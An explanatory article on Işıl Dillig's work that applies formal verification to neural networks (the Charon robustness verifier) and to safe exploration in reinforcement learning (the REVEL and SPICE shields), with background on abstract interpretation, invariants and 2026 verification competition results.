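# Işıl Dillig on verifying neural networks and keeping learning agents safe

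## Who is Işıl Dillig, and which ideas from program verification does her AI work use?

Işıl Dillig is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. She works on program verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, and on program synthesis, which means generating programs automatically from examples or descriptions. She and her colleagues have also applied verification methods to neural networks and to software agents that learn by trial and error.

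Dillig earned all three of her degrees at Stanford. For her doctoral thesis, *Precise and automatic verification of container-manipulating programs* (2011), she built an analysis that tracks what goes into and out of lists, arrays and similar structures and could handle real programs of up to 100,000 lines. She then taught at the College of William & Mary and worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. According to Davidson (2026), in *Steering the Future of Computer Science*, she arrived in Austin in 2013 and now chairs the computer science department. She leads the UToPiA research group there. The group's work on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, led to the security company Veridise. She co-founded the company in 2021 and is its president, according to Veridise's *Our blockchain security company*.

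SIGPLAN, the programming-languages branch of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gave Dillig its Robin Milner Young Researcher Award in 2025. The award is for people within about 20 years of starting their careers. The selection committee recognised her work on program analysis, verification and synthesis, and singled out her "pioneering the integration of machine learning with formal methods", which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Most of the committee's examples used machine learning to support formal methods, such as reinforcement learning that helps to verify programs. Her papers on neural networks and learning agents mostly do the reverse, using formal methods to check the learned system.

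### Testing and proof

In an interview for Veridise's *Meet our team*, Dillig described her doctoral work as developing automated techniques "to find bugs in programs or to prove that none exist". A proof covers every possible input, while a test only checks the result of running the program on one.

Dijkstra made the classic case for proofs in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will meet only a tiny fraction of those pairs in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so it has to work for all of them. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. In his view, the only hope of showing convincingly that a mechanism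 is correct is to reason from its internal structure rather than treat it as a black box.

A proof also needs a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. It usually has two parts, a condition on the input and a condition on the output. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives a very small example: if x is at most 0.1, then x + 1 is at most 1. This is false, since x = 0.1 gives 1.1. A concrete input that violates the specification, like this one, is called a counterexample. One counterexample is enough to disprove a property, whereas in the multiplier's case no feasible number of passed tests would prove it.

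A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program meets a specification. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone. A tool that always answers "don't know" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" is complete. No verifier can be both for arbitrary programs, because no algorithm can settle every question about every program. For narrower classes of programs, a verifier can be both, but it may be slow.

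People who build verifiers therefore tend to keep soundness and give up some completeness, which leads to false alarms. In the biography she supplied for PLDI's *Announcement of winners for the Student Research Competition* (PLDI is a programming-languages conference), Dillig described the challenge as designing analyses that are sound, raise few false alarms, and still work on large programs. These goals conflict with one another.

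### Abstract interpretation

Dijkstra's multiplier had too many inputs to try one at a time. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, avoids this problem by running a program on whole sets of inputs. Arbitrary sets are awkward to store and calculate with, so the analysis uses only sets from a family of simple shapes, called the abstract domain. If the true set of results does not have one of these shapes, the analysis uses a larger set that contains it.

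The simplest domain consists of intervals. If x lies in [0, 10], then x + 1 lies in [1, 11], so two additions cover infinitely many inputs. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. Negating an interval flips the signs of its ends and swaps them.

Now take a program that computes x − x, for x in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but the analysis gets there in steps:

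- x lies in [0, 1], so −x lies in [−1, 0].
- The lower ends add up to 0 + (−1) = −1, and the upper ends to 1 + 0 = 1.
- The result therefore lies in [−1, 1].

This is safe, because the true answer is inside the interval, but it is very imprecise. To reach the upper end, x would have to be 1 in its first appearance and 0 in its second, which the analysis allows because intervals don't capture that the two are the same number.

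Whether this imprecision matters depends on the specification. The interval [−1, 1] is enough to prove that the output stays below 2. It can't prove that the output stays below 0.5, because it extends to 1. That property is still true, so there is no counterexample to find either. Albarghouthi points out that when a method of this kind fails, the user does not learn whether the property holds.

A richer domain, the zonotope, fixes this example. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. If x is written as 0.5 + 0.5e, then −x is −0.5 − 0.5e, so the e's cancel and the sum is exactly 0. Zonotopes require more bookkeeping at every step.

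### Inductive invariants

Pushing sets forward works well when a program stops after a known number of steps, but many programs loop, and a controller may run indefinitely. For example, suppose a system's state is a single number x that starts in [0, 1] and becomes 0.5x + 1 at every step, and we want to prove that x never exceeds 3. Interval analysis puts x in [1, 1.5] after one step, [1.5, 1.75] after two and [1.75, 1.875] after three. These intervals are all below 3, but each calculation covers only one more step, so this method can't cover every step if the system runs indefinitely.

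An inductive invariant covers all the steps at once. It is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and cannot be left in one step. The interval [0, 2] is an inductive invariant here. It contains the starting interval [0, 1] and nothing above 3. If x is in [0, 2], then 0.5x is in [0, 1], so the next state is in [1, 2], which lies within [0, 2]. The system therefore stays in [0, 2] at every step and never reaches x > 3.

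This is ordinary mathematical induction, which Dijkstra called the only pattern of reasoning he knew of that could cope with loops. One of his examples is a two-line fragment from a division routine that halves a number d, then subtracts d from a remainder r if d is no larger than r. The invariant is 0 ≤ r < d. After the halving, r is less than twice the new d. If d is at most r, the subtraction brings r below d without making it negative. Otherwise, r is already below d. With r = 5 and d = 8, the fragment halves d to 4 and leaves r = 1.

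Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one. In the first example, the reasonable-looking guess [0, 1.9] fails because 1.9 goes to 1.95, which is outside the set. The larger set [0, 4] keeps every state inside it but is useless because it includes unsafe states. Much of verification research is the search for sets that avoid both problems, and Dillig listed generating loop invariants among her topics in her PLDI biography.

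### Weakest preconditions

One can also reason backwards from a desired result to what must be true beforehand. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition before a step that guarantees a given condition after it.

Suppose the step turns x into x + 1 and the result must be positive. Substituting x + 1 for the result gives x + 1 > 0, so x must exceed −1. Requiring x > 5 would also guarantee a positive result but would exclude harmless inputs such as 0, while requiring only x > −2 would allow −1.5, which becomes −0.5. For a longer program, one repeats the substitution from the last step to the first. If a program doubles x and then adds 1, the value just before the addition must exceed −1, so x must exceed −0.5.

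The same substitution can limit a choice of action before the action is taken. If a vehicle at position 8 is about to move forward by a distance a, and must not pass position 10, then 8 + a ≤ 10, so a can be at most 2.

### Neural networks and learning agents

A neural network is a program too. It turns one list of numbers into another using two kinds of step. A linear step multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, then adds up the results and a constant. A ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A linear step followed by a ReLU can make the tiny network max(0, 2x + 1), which turns 3 into 7 and −2 into 0. Practical networks stack many layers of these steps. A network for reading handwritten digits might take in 784 brightness values, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and return a score for each digit.

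Abstract interpretation applies directly to neural networks. If x lies in [−2, 3], then 2x + 1 lies in [−3, 7]. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two endpoints gives [0, 7]. Networks are easier to analyze than ordinary code in one respect, because a single pass through a network needs no loop invariant. Albarghouthi notes that networks have no real loops, since even those that appear to loop repeat a number of times fixed by the length of the input.

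Neural networks are hard to verify partly because of their size. They have many parameters, which are the multipliers and constants, and each ReLU splits the calculation into two cases. A network with only 30 ReLUs can therefore have up to 2³⁰ combinations of cases, about a billion. Exact methods translate the network into a logical formula and give it to a solver. The formula grows only in proportion to the network, but solving it is an NP-complete problem, a kind for which no known method is fast in every case. Exact methods also usually treat the network as arithmetic on real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds, so a proof can be sound for the idealised network and still miss an error caused by rounding.

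A network also has no readable structure. Dijkstra wanted programmers to produce something "usefully structured", so that a proof could follow the program piece by piece. Ordinary code has named variables and loops that somebody wrote for a reason, and these give hints about which invariant to try. A network is mostly arithmetic, and training adjusts its parameters until the outputs fit the examples, without arranging them in a way that a person could read.

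A proof needs a precisely stated property, and nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is largely why people train networks to do it. People can write down partial properties, however. Albarghouthi takes an example from 2017 work by Katz and colleagues on a network that steers an aircraft away from others. The network scores the possible manoeuvres, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The property is that if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and far slower, the score for doing nothing should be below 1,500. Writing this property took knowledge of aircraft, and it is still far from a definition of safe flying. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think specification is harder than verification. This seems largely right for networks, and it limits the value of any proof, even when the verifier is sound.

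Reinforcement learning reintroduces the loop. An agent repeatedly observes its state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy, which is often a neural network. The agent learns by trying actions, and the training procedure changes the policy to favour those that led to more reward. The agent's state after a thousand steps depends on a thousand choices, so a proof that it never reaches a bad state will typically need an inductive invariant. Learning also creates a difficulty that ordinary programs do not have, because the agent may try actions that the specification forbids.

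Dillig and her co-authors used these tools in a system called Charon, which checks whether neural networks are robust to small changes in their input, and in REVEL and SPICE, which address the safety of reinforcement learning agents during training.

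## How can a neural network be proved robust, and what did Charon add?

A neural network can misclassify an input after a change too small for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), which Dillig wrote with Anderson, Pailoor and one other colleague, shows a picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon after a tiny change, and two nearly identical sound recordings that a speech recogniser transcribes as "How are you?" and "Open the door". The paper's tool, Charon, searches a given region of inputs for adversarial examples and tries to prove that there are none.

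The property that Charon checks is local robustness, which the paper writes as a pair (I, K). I is a region of inputs, such as all versions of one photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. K is the label that every input in I should receive. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest, so it is convenient to work with the margin:

F(x) = score of K at x − highest score of any other class at x

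The network is robust on I if F(x) is above 0 for every x in I. Any x in I with F(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample.

### Searching for violations and proving their absence

The quickest way to find a counterexample is gradient search. It starts at a point in I, finds the small change that would reduce F fastest, makes that change and repeats, moving back into I whenever a step leaves it. If F reaches 0 or less, the search has disproved the property. Otherwise the property remains unsettled, because the search may have stopped where small changes no longer reduce F, while a counterexample exists elsewhere in I.

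Abstract interpretation, by contrast, can prove robustness. It computes a shape for the outputs, and if K has the highest score everywhere in that shape, the network is robust on I. If not, the network may still be robust.

How often this happens depends on the abstract domain. Zonotopes, with their shared variables, lose no precision in linear steps, but they can lose precision at ReLUs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ReLU causes no loss when its input is always positive or always negative, because it then acts as a straight line. When the input could have either sign, no zonotope can match the bend, so the analysis uses a straight line plus a new variable for the error.

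A powerset domain reduces this loss by keeping several shapes instead of one. It can cut a zonotope in two where the ReLU bends and carry both halves forward separately. In an example from the Charon paper, merging the halves adds an output where both classes score 1.2, so the proof fails. Neither half contains an output that violates the property, so keeping them separate proves it. The number of shapes can double at each ReLU that causes a split, so practical tools limit it.

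### Charon's loop

Charon alternates between the two methods:

1. Run a gradient search for the point x* in I with the lowest margin.
2. If F(x*) ≤ 0, return x* as a counterexample and stop.
3. Otherwise, choose an abstract domain and try to prove the property on I.
4. If the proof fails, cut I in two and repeat the whole procedure on each piece.

The property holds if Charon proves it on every piece, since the pieces together cover I. Abstract interpretation loses less precision on a smaller piece, and a gradient search is less likely to miss a counterexample there. Charon can also work on many pieces in parallel because they are independent.

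One of the paper's examples is small enough to do by hand. The network has a single input x and two classes, 0 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2x + 1)
- score of class 0 = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1
- score of class 1 = −h₁ + h₂ + 2

At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 3, so the network picks class 1. (The paper misprints the 2 as a 1.) Suppose we want to prove that it picks class 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. Subtracting the scores gives F(x) = 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1), because h₂ cancels. ReLU(x − 1) is 0 throughout this region, so the true margin is always 1.

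Interval analysis doesn't capture this. It computes that h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies in [0, 3], which puts the score of class 0 in [1, 4] and that of class 1 in [2, 5]. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. On a smaller piece of the input interval, the proof succeeds only if h₂ varies by less than 1. Repeated halving therefore needs seven pieces: [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, −0.25], [−0.25, 0] and the four quarters of [0, 1].

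Zonotopes need only one attempt. The analysis represents x as e, with e in [−1, 1]. Then 2x + 1 is 1 + 2e, which can be negative or positive, so the analysis approximates h₂ as 1.125 + 1.5e + 0.375e′, where e′ is a new error variable. This approximation is loose, since it allows values down to −0.75 and a ReLU never outputs a negative number, but both scores contain the same expression, so it cancels and leaves a margin of exactly 1.

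If the region is extended to [−1, 2], the property is false. The margin falls once x passes 1, reaches 0 at x = 4/3 and is −2 at x = 2, where the scores are 8 and 6. But a gradient search that starts anywhere below 1 has no direction to follow, because the gradient there is zero. No sound proof can succeed either, so Charon splits the region. If it splits at 0.5, a search from the middle of the right-hand piece starts at 1.25, where F slopes downwards, and reaches a counterexample.

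### The learned verification policy

The loop leaves open which domain to try and where to cut. Intervals are fast but imprecise, while a powerset of many zonotopes is precise but can be very slow. Anderson and colleagues saw no obvious rule for either choice, so they had Charon learn a rule, which they call a verification policy.

The verification policy looks at four numbers:

- the distance from the centre of the region to x*
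- the margin at x*
- the steepness of the network at x*
- the average length of the region's sides

It multiplies them by a table of learned weights and converts the results into decisions. It picks intervals or zonotopes for the proof, and the maximum number of shapes. To cut the region, it picks either the longest side or the input with the most influence on K's score, then a position between the centre and x*.

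The authors set the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a tuning method suited to cases where each trial is slow. It builds a statistical model of how the weights affect performance and uses it to choose which weights to try next. The training problems were just 12 robustness properties of a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The penalty for each problem was the time taken to solve it, or 1,400 seconds if it was still unsolved after 700. The authors then used the resulting weights on image classifiers. They suspect that so few examples were enough because a rule based on four numbers has little room to overfit.

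Learning the verification policy is a sensible use of machine learning in a verifier, because a poor policy can waste hours but can't make Charon report a false property as proved. The abstract interpreter still has to produce every proof.

### Why Charon stops, and what δ costs

The loop described so far might never end, because a region could contain a counterexample that the gradient search keeps missing, however small the pieces become. Anderson and colleagues therefore replace the test F(x*) ≤ 0 with F(x*) ≤ δ, where δ is a small positive number.

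Every cut shrinks the pieces by at least some fixed factor, and the shapes containing their outputs shrink in proportion. Eventually a piece is so small that any two outputs in its shape differ by less than δ/2 in every score. If the margin at x* is δ or less, Charon returns x* and stops. If it is more than δ, moving elsewhere in the shape can lower K's score by less than δ/2 and raise a rival's by less than δ/2, so the margin stays above 0 everywhere in the shape and the proof succeeds.

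Charon guarantees δ-completeness, which means that whenever it does not prove a property, it returns a point whose margin is at most δ. It may therefore report a near-violation as a violation. In the example above, the network classifies every point in [−1, 1.32] as class 1, but the margin at 1.32 is only 0.04, so with δ = 0.1 Charon could return 1.32 as a counterexample. Running the network on that point would show that it is not a real violation, but the property would remain unsettled until someone tried a smaller δ.

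The guarantee that Charon eventually stops is also weak in practice. Halving a region along each of 784 varying pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Charon is practical only when it needs a tiny fraction of those cuts, and it runs out of time on hard problems.

### What the experiments found

Dillig and her coauthors tested Charon on 602 problems across seven networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small colour photographs (CIFAR). Six networks were fully connected, with three to nine layers of up to 200 units, and one was convolutional. In each problem, every pixel above a brightness threshold could take any value between its original value and full brightness, and the other pixels stayed fixed. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem.

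Charon solved 84.7% more problems than AI², an earlier verifier that uses abstract interpretation alone, when AI² used plain zonotopes, and 59.7% more when it used powersets of up to 64 zonotopes. Charon's developers had no access to the original AI², so they wrote their own version from its published description. AI² also cannot produce counterexamples, so some of Charon's lead comes from problems where the property was false, which AI² could not solve.

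The other two tools, ReluVal and Reluplex, could not handle the convolutional network. On the remaining 585 problems, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which splits regions by a fixed rule, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, an exact solver. Charon also found counterexamples for 123 properties, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal found none. This difference in counterexamples is the clearest result in the paper, and it came from adding a standard gradient search.

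The evidence for the learned verification policy is weaker. On properties that were true, ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% as many problems as Charon, and the authors attribute the difference to learning. But the two tools also use different abstract domains and code. Running Charon with a simple hand-written rule would have isolated the effect of learning. The authors say they could not put ReluVal's strategy inside Charon because their software library lacked ReluVal's abstract domain.

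### Neural network verification in 2026

These scores are now dated. The field has held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020, and Charon was not among the 13 tools in the latest round. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. It also won every year from 2021 to 2024.

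α,β-CROWN relies on linear bound propagation, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe in detail. The method traps each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z lies in [−1, 3], for instance, the output is never above the line 0.75(z + 1), which joins the two ends of the bend. Chaining such lines back through the layers gives an upper and a lower bound on the output as linear functions of the original input. The tool then adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to make the bounds as tight as possible.

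If the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem, as Charon does. On large networks it usually splits on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, rather than dividing the input region, and a graphics processor handles thousands of the resulting cases at once. Charon's pattern of searching, attempting a proof and splitting is still common, but the bounds and the hardware have improved a great deal. Zonotopes are also still used, including by PyRAT, which came third.

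Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. A team at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts include missing counterexamples.

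The main-track result of 94% solved somewhat overstates what the field can do, because entrants vote on which problems count. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient search and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, settled 1,551 of them. Researchers can easily find harder problems. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The tool failed to settle 5% of the properties within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for the worst network. That network labelled 85% of its test images correctly, but the tool could certify only 60% as both correct and robust.

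### How far this is from large language models

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, is slightly bigger than the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 124 million. Yet verification has progressed much further for image classifiers than for language models, so size is only part of the difficulty.

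Much of the rest comes from attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different words. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. An ordinary linear step multiplies an uncertain quantity by a fixed number, but attention multiplies two uncertain quantities together, and straight lines bound such products poorly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage". They tested their method on small models that judge whether text is positive or negative.

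In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads), if both can vary within boxes. Existing transformer verifiers give no guarantee of how loose their bounds are, so when one fails to certify a model, nobody can tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is bad. Ataei's method limits the error, and its bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of linear bound propagation, but it covers only one head at a time, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144.

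Attempts to verify all of GPT-2 have had modest results. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checking whether the model's predicted next token stays the same under small numerical changes, and certifying 40% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. The calculation includes a safety multiplier chosen by experiment, so these certificates are weaker than proofs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) obtained exact proofs about how a model of GPT-2's size closes quotation marks, but only for 1,280 fixed prompts and only after rebuilding the relevant part of the model to make it easier to verify.

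A useful region is also harder to define for text. Pixels vary continuously, so a box around an image is natural, but sentences are sequences of separate tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, some 350 times the number of input pairs that made Dijkstra's multiplier impossible to test. The models behind current chatbots are vastly larger than GPT-2 and read far longer texts.

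### Does robustness around chosen inputs matter?

Even a perfect verifier of local robustness would check only the regions of the input space that someone chose, usually small ones around images in a test set. Athavale and colleagues call this "partial assurance" and argue for global robustness, which compares every pair of nearby inputs.

Global robustness needs a careful definition because any useful classifier has boundaries between its classes, and two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore require nearby inputs to get the same label only when the network's confidence is high for both. Their tool handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, while earlier work handled at most 15. Local verifiers can still handle much larger networks.

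Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a different objection, about networks in use. They stress that a certificate shows only that the label is constant near an input, which doesn't make the label correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified at every input. An attacker's altered image can also be certified if the network gives the same wrong label to everything near it. Cullen and colleagues worry that talk of guarantees will give users a false sense of security.

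This criticism applies less to Charon's definition than to certificates used in deployment. In the pair (I, K), the user supplies K. If K is the true label of everything in the region, a proof shows that the network is correct throughout the region as well as consistent. This works for test images because people have already labelled them. A deployed system has no such label for a new image, so it can only use its own prediction as K.

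Both objections are much weaker when the inputs are few and meaningful. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, so a region can cover a whole class of situations instead of the surroundings of one example. The 2026 competition included a set of small control problems, each with two to six state variables. The verifier had to show, for every state within given bounds, that a learned set of safe states satisfies the safety constraints and that the controlled system cannot leave that set. Such a proof covers how a system behaves over time, unlike a proof about the label of a single image.

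## How can an agent be kept safe while it is still learning?

The networks in those control problems had finished training before anyone verified them. A reinforcement learning agent is harder to keep safe because it acts while it is still learning and may try unsafe actions. A car that learns to follow another by trial and error will sometimes get too close. Safe exploration is reinforcement learning in which the agent must respect safety constraints both during and after training.

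The usual approach is to penalize or limit safety violations. With DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), a standard algorithm that only maximizes reward, the experimenter can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. CPO (constrained policy optimization) counts violations separately from reward and tries to keep their expected total below a limit. Individual accidents can still happen when the expected total is low, and the agent learns which actions are unsafe partly by taking them.

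The alternative of verifying the network after every update and rejecting any update that fails would be too slow, because training updates a network thousands of times and each verification takes a long time. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) report in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* that the best existing tools could not verify any network from their ten test problems within half an hour.

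### REVEL: a shield that improves during training

Their system, REVEL, gives the agent a neural network, which does the learning, and a much simpler policy called a shield. REVEL proves that the shield is safe and never verifies the network. The proof supplies an inductive invariant φ, a set of safe states that the shield never leaves. REVEL also needs a worst-case model of the environment, which lists every state that could follow a given action. At each step, the agent takes the network's action if every state that could follow it lies in φ, and otherwise takes the shield's action.

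For example, suppose a car's speed v must stay between 0 and 1. At each step the car chooses an acceleration a, and its speed changes by 0.1a, give or take 0.01. One possible shield is a = 1.8 − 2v. From any speed in [0, 1], it leads to a speed between 0.17 and 0.99, so [0, 1] is an inductive invariant. Suppose the speed is 0.9 and the network proposes a = 1. The next speed could be anything from 0.99 to 1.01, which is partly outside the invariant, so the shield replaces the action with a = 0, and the next speed is at most 0.91. If the network had proposed a = 0.8, the next speed could have been at most 0.99, and the agent would have taken the network's action.

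This check uses only the action the network outputs, so it works the same way however large the network is and however training has changed it.

A fixed shield would be enough for safety, and earlier systems used one. But a shield written before training may be very cautious, and it then keeps the agent away from states that a better shield could handle. REVEL therefore starts from a simple shield that someone has written by hand, and improves it by repeating three steps:

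1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current shield, and combine the two under the rule above.
2. Update: improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, without changing the shield or φ.
3. Project: build a new shield that imitates the improved combination as closely as possible, and prove that it is safe.

Projection is the hard part. REVEL's shields are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the states into regions and use one linear formula in each. To improve a shield, REVEL cuts a region in two and adjusts the formula in each half to match the network more closely. Before each adjustment, it uses abstract interpretation to prove that a whole box of similar formulas is safe, then keeps the adjusted formula inside that box.

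In the car example, the formula is a = c − kv, with c = 1.8 and k = 2. REVEL might first try the box in which c runs from 1.7 to 1.9 and k from 1.9 to 2.1. This box is too large, because with c and k both at 1.9, the car does not brake at v = 1 and its speed could reach 1.01. If REVEL trims the box so that k is at least 2, the highest possible next speed is exactly 1, and every formula in the box is safe. Proofs like this are feasible because they are about linear formulas, and no step of the cycle requires a proof about a network.

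### What the shield costs in performance

Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on REVEL's regret, which is how much worse its shields perform on average than the best possible shield. The bound grows in proportion to

σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

Here T is the number of rounds of lifting, updating and projecting, and ε is the error in projection. σ and β measure the noise and bias in the estimates that guide learning, L measures how abruptly the effect of changing the policy can vary, and ζ is the probability that the shield intervenes. More rounds of training reduce 1/T but do not directly reduce ζ. When the shield intervenes, the result does not depend on the network's proposal, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that cost is a convex function of the policy, so the bound is better read as an explanation of what slows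 learning than as a prediction.

Shielding does not have to reduce long-run performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can do as well as the best safe policy if its safety filter is perfect. A perfect filter overrides an action only when the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. This result is compatible with REVEL's bound because REVEL's invariants may cover only part of that set, in which case its shield may intervene unnecessarily.

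### REVEL's results and its worst-case model

The ten test problems were small control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, steering a robot around an obstacle and following another car. DDPG and CPO each violated safety in eight of them. In the car-following task, CPO averaged 673 violations per training run, and the paper shows policies trained with both algorithms still crashing into the car ahead. REVEL's policy approached the car and then braked in time.

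REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks. It did better than a version of itself that never updated the shield on only four tasks, though the difference was very large on two of those. Updating the shield took 87% of the training time on average across the eight harder tasks, and in the slowest case REVEL spent nearly eight hours producing five new shields. On the other two tasks, where the safety properties were simple, updating took less than a tenth of the training time.

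The safety guarantees hold only if the worst-case model covers how the system really behaves. Anderson and colleagues built each task's model by hand from its physics, and replaced curved functions such as sines with straight lines above and below them. If a gust of wind can add 0.05 to the speed of the car in the example but the model allows for only 0.01, the car can break the speed limit even though every proof is valid. The experiments also guaranteed each safety property for only a fixed number of steps, whereas an inductive invariant would guarantee it for unlimited time.

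### SPICE: learning the model as well

Many environments are too poorly understood for anyone to write such a model. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) therefore introduced SPICE, which learns a model from the agent's experience. The agent acts for ten episodes, and SPICE fits a model to what happened. The policy then trains on 70 episodes simulated with that model before the agent acts again.

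SPICE uses the same model for its shield. Whenever the policy proposes an action, the shield does the following:

1. It approximates the learned model near the current state with a linear formula and a margin of error.
2. It works backwards from the requirement that the next H states are all safe. The resulting weakest precondition is a set of linear inequalities on the next H actions.
3. It finds the sequence of actions that satisfies these inequalities and whose first action is closest to the proposed one. The agent takes that first action, and the shield repeats the calculation at the next step.

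The third step is a quadratic programming problem, which means minimising a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

The paper's own example is a car with the same speed rule as above. Its speed is 0.9, the limit is 1, and the shield looks two steps ahead. Assuming the worst error each time:

- After one step the speed could be 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01. This must be at most 1, so a₀ ≤ 0.9.
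- After two steps it could be 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02. This must also be at most 1, so a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8.

If the policy proposes a₀ = 1, the closest safe choice is 0.9, because the car can then brake slightly with a₁ = −0.1. The paper's answer is 0.8, which is correct only if the car cannot brake. The REVEL-style shield in the earlier example replaced the same proposal with 0, a much bigger change.

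Obstacles complicate the calculation because the safe states no longer form a single region with flat sides. SPICE divides the safe space into several such regions and requires the agent to stay in one of them for all H steps. With four regions and five steps, this means solving four problems instead of one for each of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of regions. This requirement also rules out some safe routes, although the agent can still move between regions where they overlap.

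### How safe is "probably safe"?

SPICE's guarantee depends on δ_M, the probability that the learned model's prediction is wrong by more than the allowed error on a given step. The agent is safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^i, because the prediction has to stay within that error on every step. If δ_M is 1%, the bound is 95% after five steps, the horizon used in the experiments. The theorem does not extend beyond that horizon, and if it did, the bound would be only 37% after 100 steps.

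The theorem also assumes that the shield can always find a safe sequence of actions. When it finds none, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller that cannot always keep the agent safe. If the shield looks further ahead, the model's errors add up over the extra steps, and the inequalities may become impossible to satisfy. On several tasks, very long horizons led to more violations.

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE against CPO and CSC-MBPO on the same ten tasks as REVEL. CSC-MBPO is SPICE with a different shield, a neural network that learns to predict whether an action will eventually lead to a violation. They wrote their own version of this kind of shield because the original code was not available.

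SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO on average, and 73% fewer than CSC-MBPO. Its policies earned about as much reward as CSC-MBPO's and, in most tasks, nearly as much as CPO's. The averages are geometric means of the ratios on each task, and two tasks strongly affect them. In one, a car must rock its way out of a valley without going over the wrong side, and SPICE had 6 violations to CSC-MBPO's 2,389. In the other, a robot must avoid an obstacle off to one side, and SPICE had 2 violations to CSC-MBPO's 124. Without these two tasks, the average reduction relative to CSC-MBPO falls from 73% to about 8%, while the reduction relative to CPO is still 64%. The evidence that SPICE is safer than CPO is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its symbolic shield is better than a neural one.

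SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on three tasks: car-following (286 against 137), a race around an obstacle (1,169 against 1,047) and steering around an obstacle in the direct path (1,861 against 1,773). The paper suggests that this happened because a linear approximation can be inaccurate and because a shield that looks five steps ahead can miss dangers that a neural network trained on long-term outcomes may detect.

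REVEL provides a proof of safety that depends on a correct model, while SPICE needs no model in advance but provides a shield that is only probably safe. SPICE also offers no protection at the start, because its first policy acts at random before there is any model to check it against. That would be unacceptable for a machine that could injure someone in its first ten episodes. The SPICE paper suggests starting with a cautious model and refining it. The two papers' violation counts can't show which system is safer in practice, because their set-ups evidently differ. On one of the road tasks, CPO averaged 8,526 violations in the REVEL paper and had none in the SPICE paper.

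### Dynamic model predictive shielding

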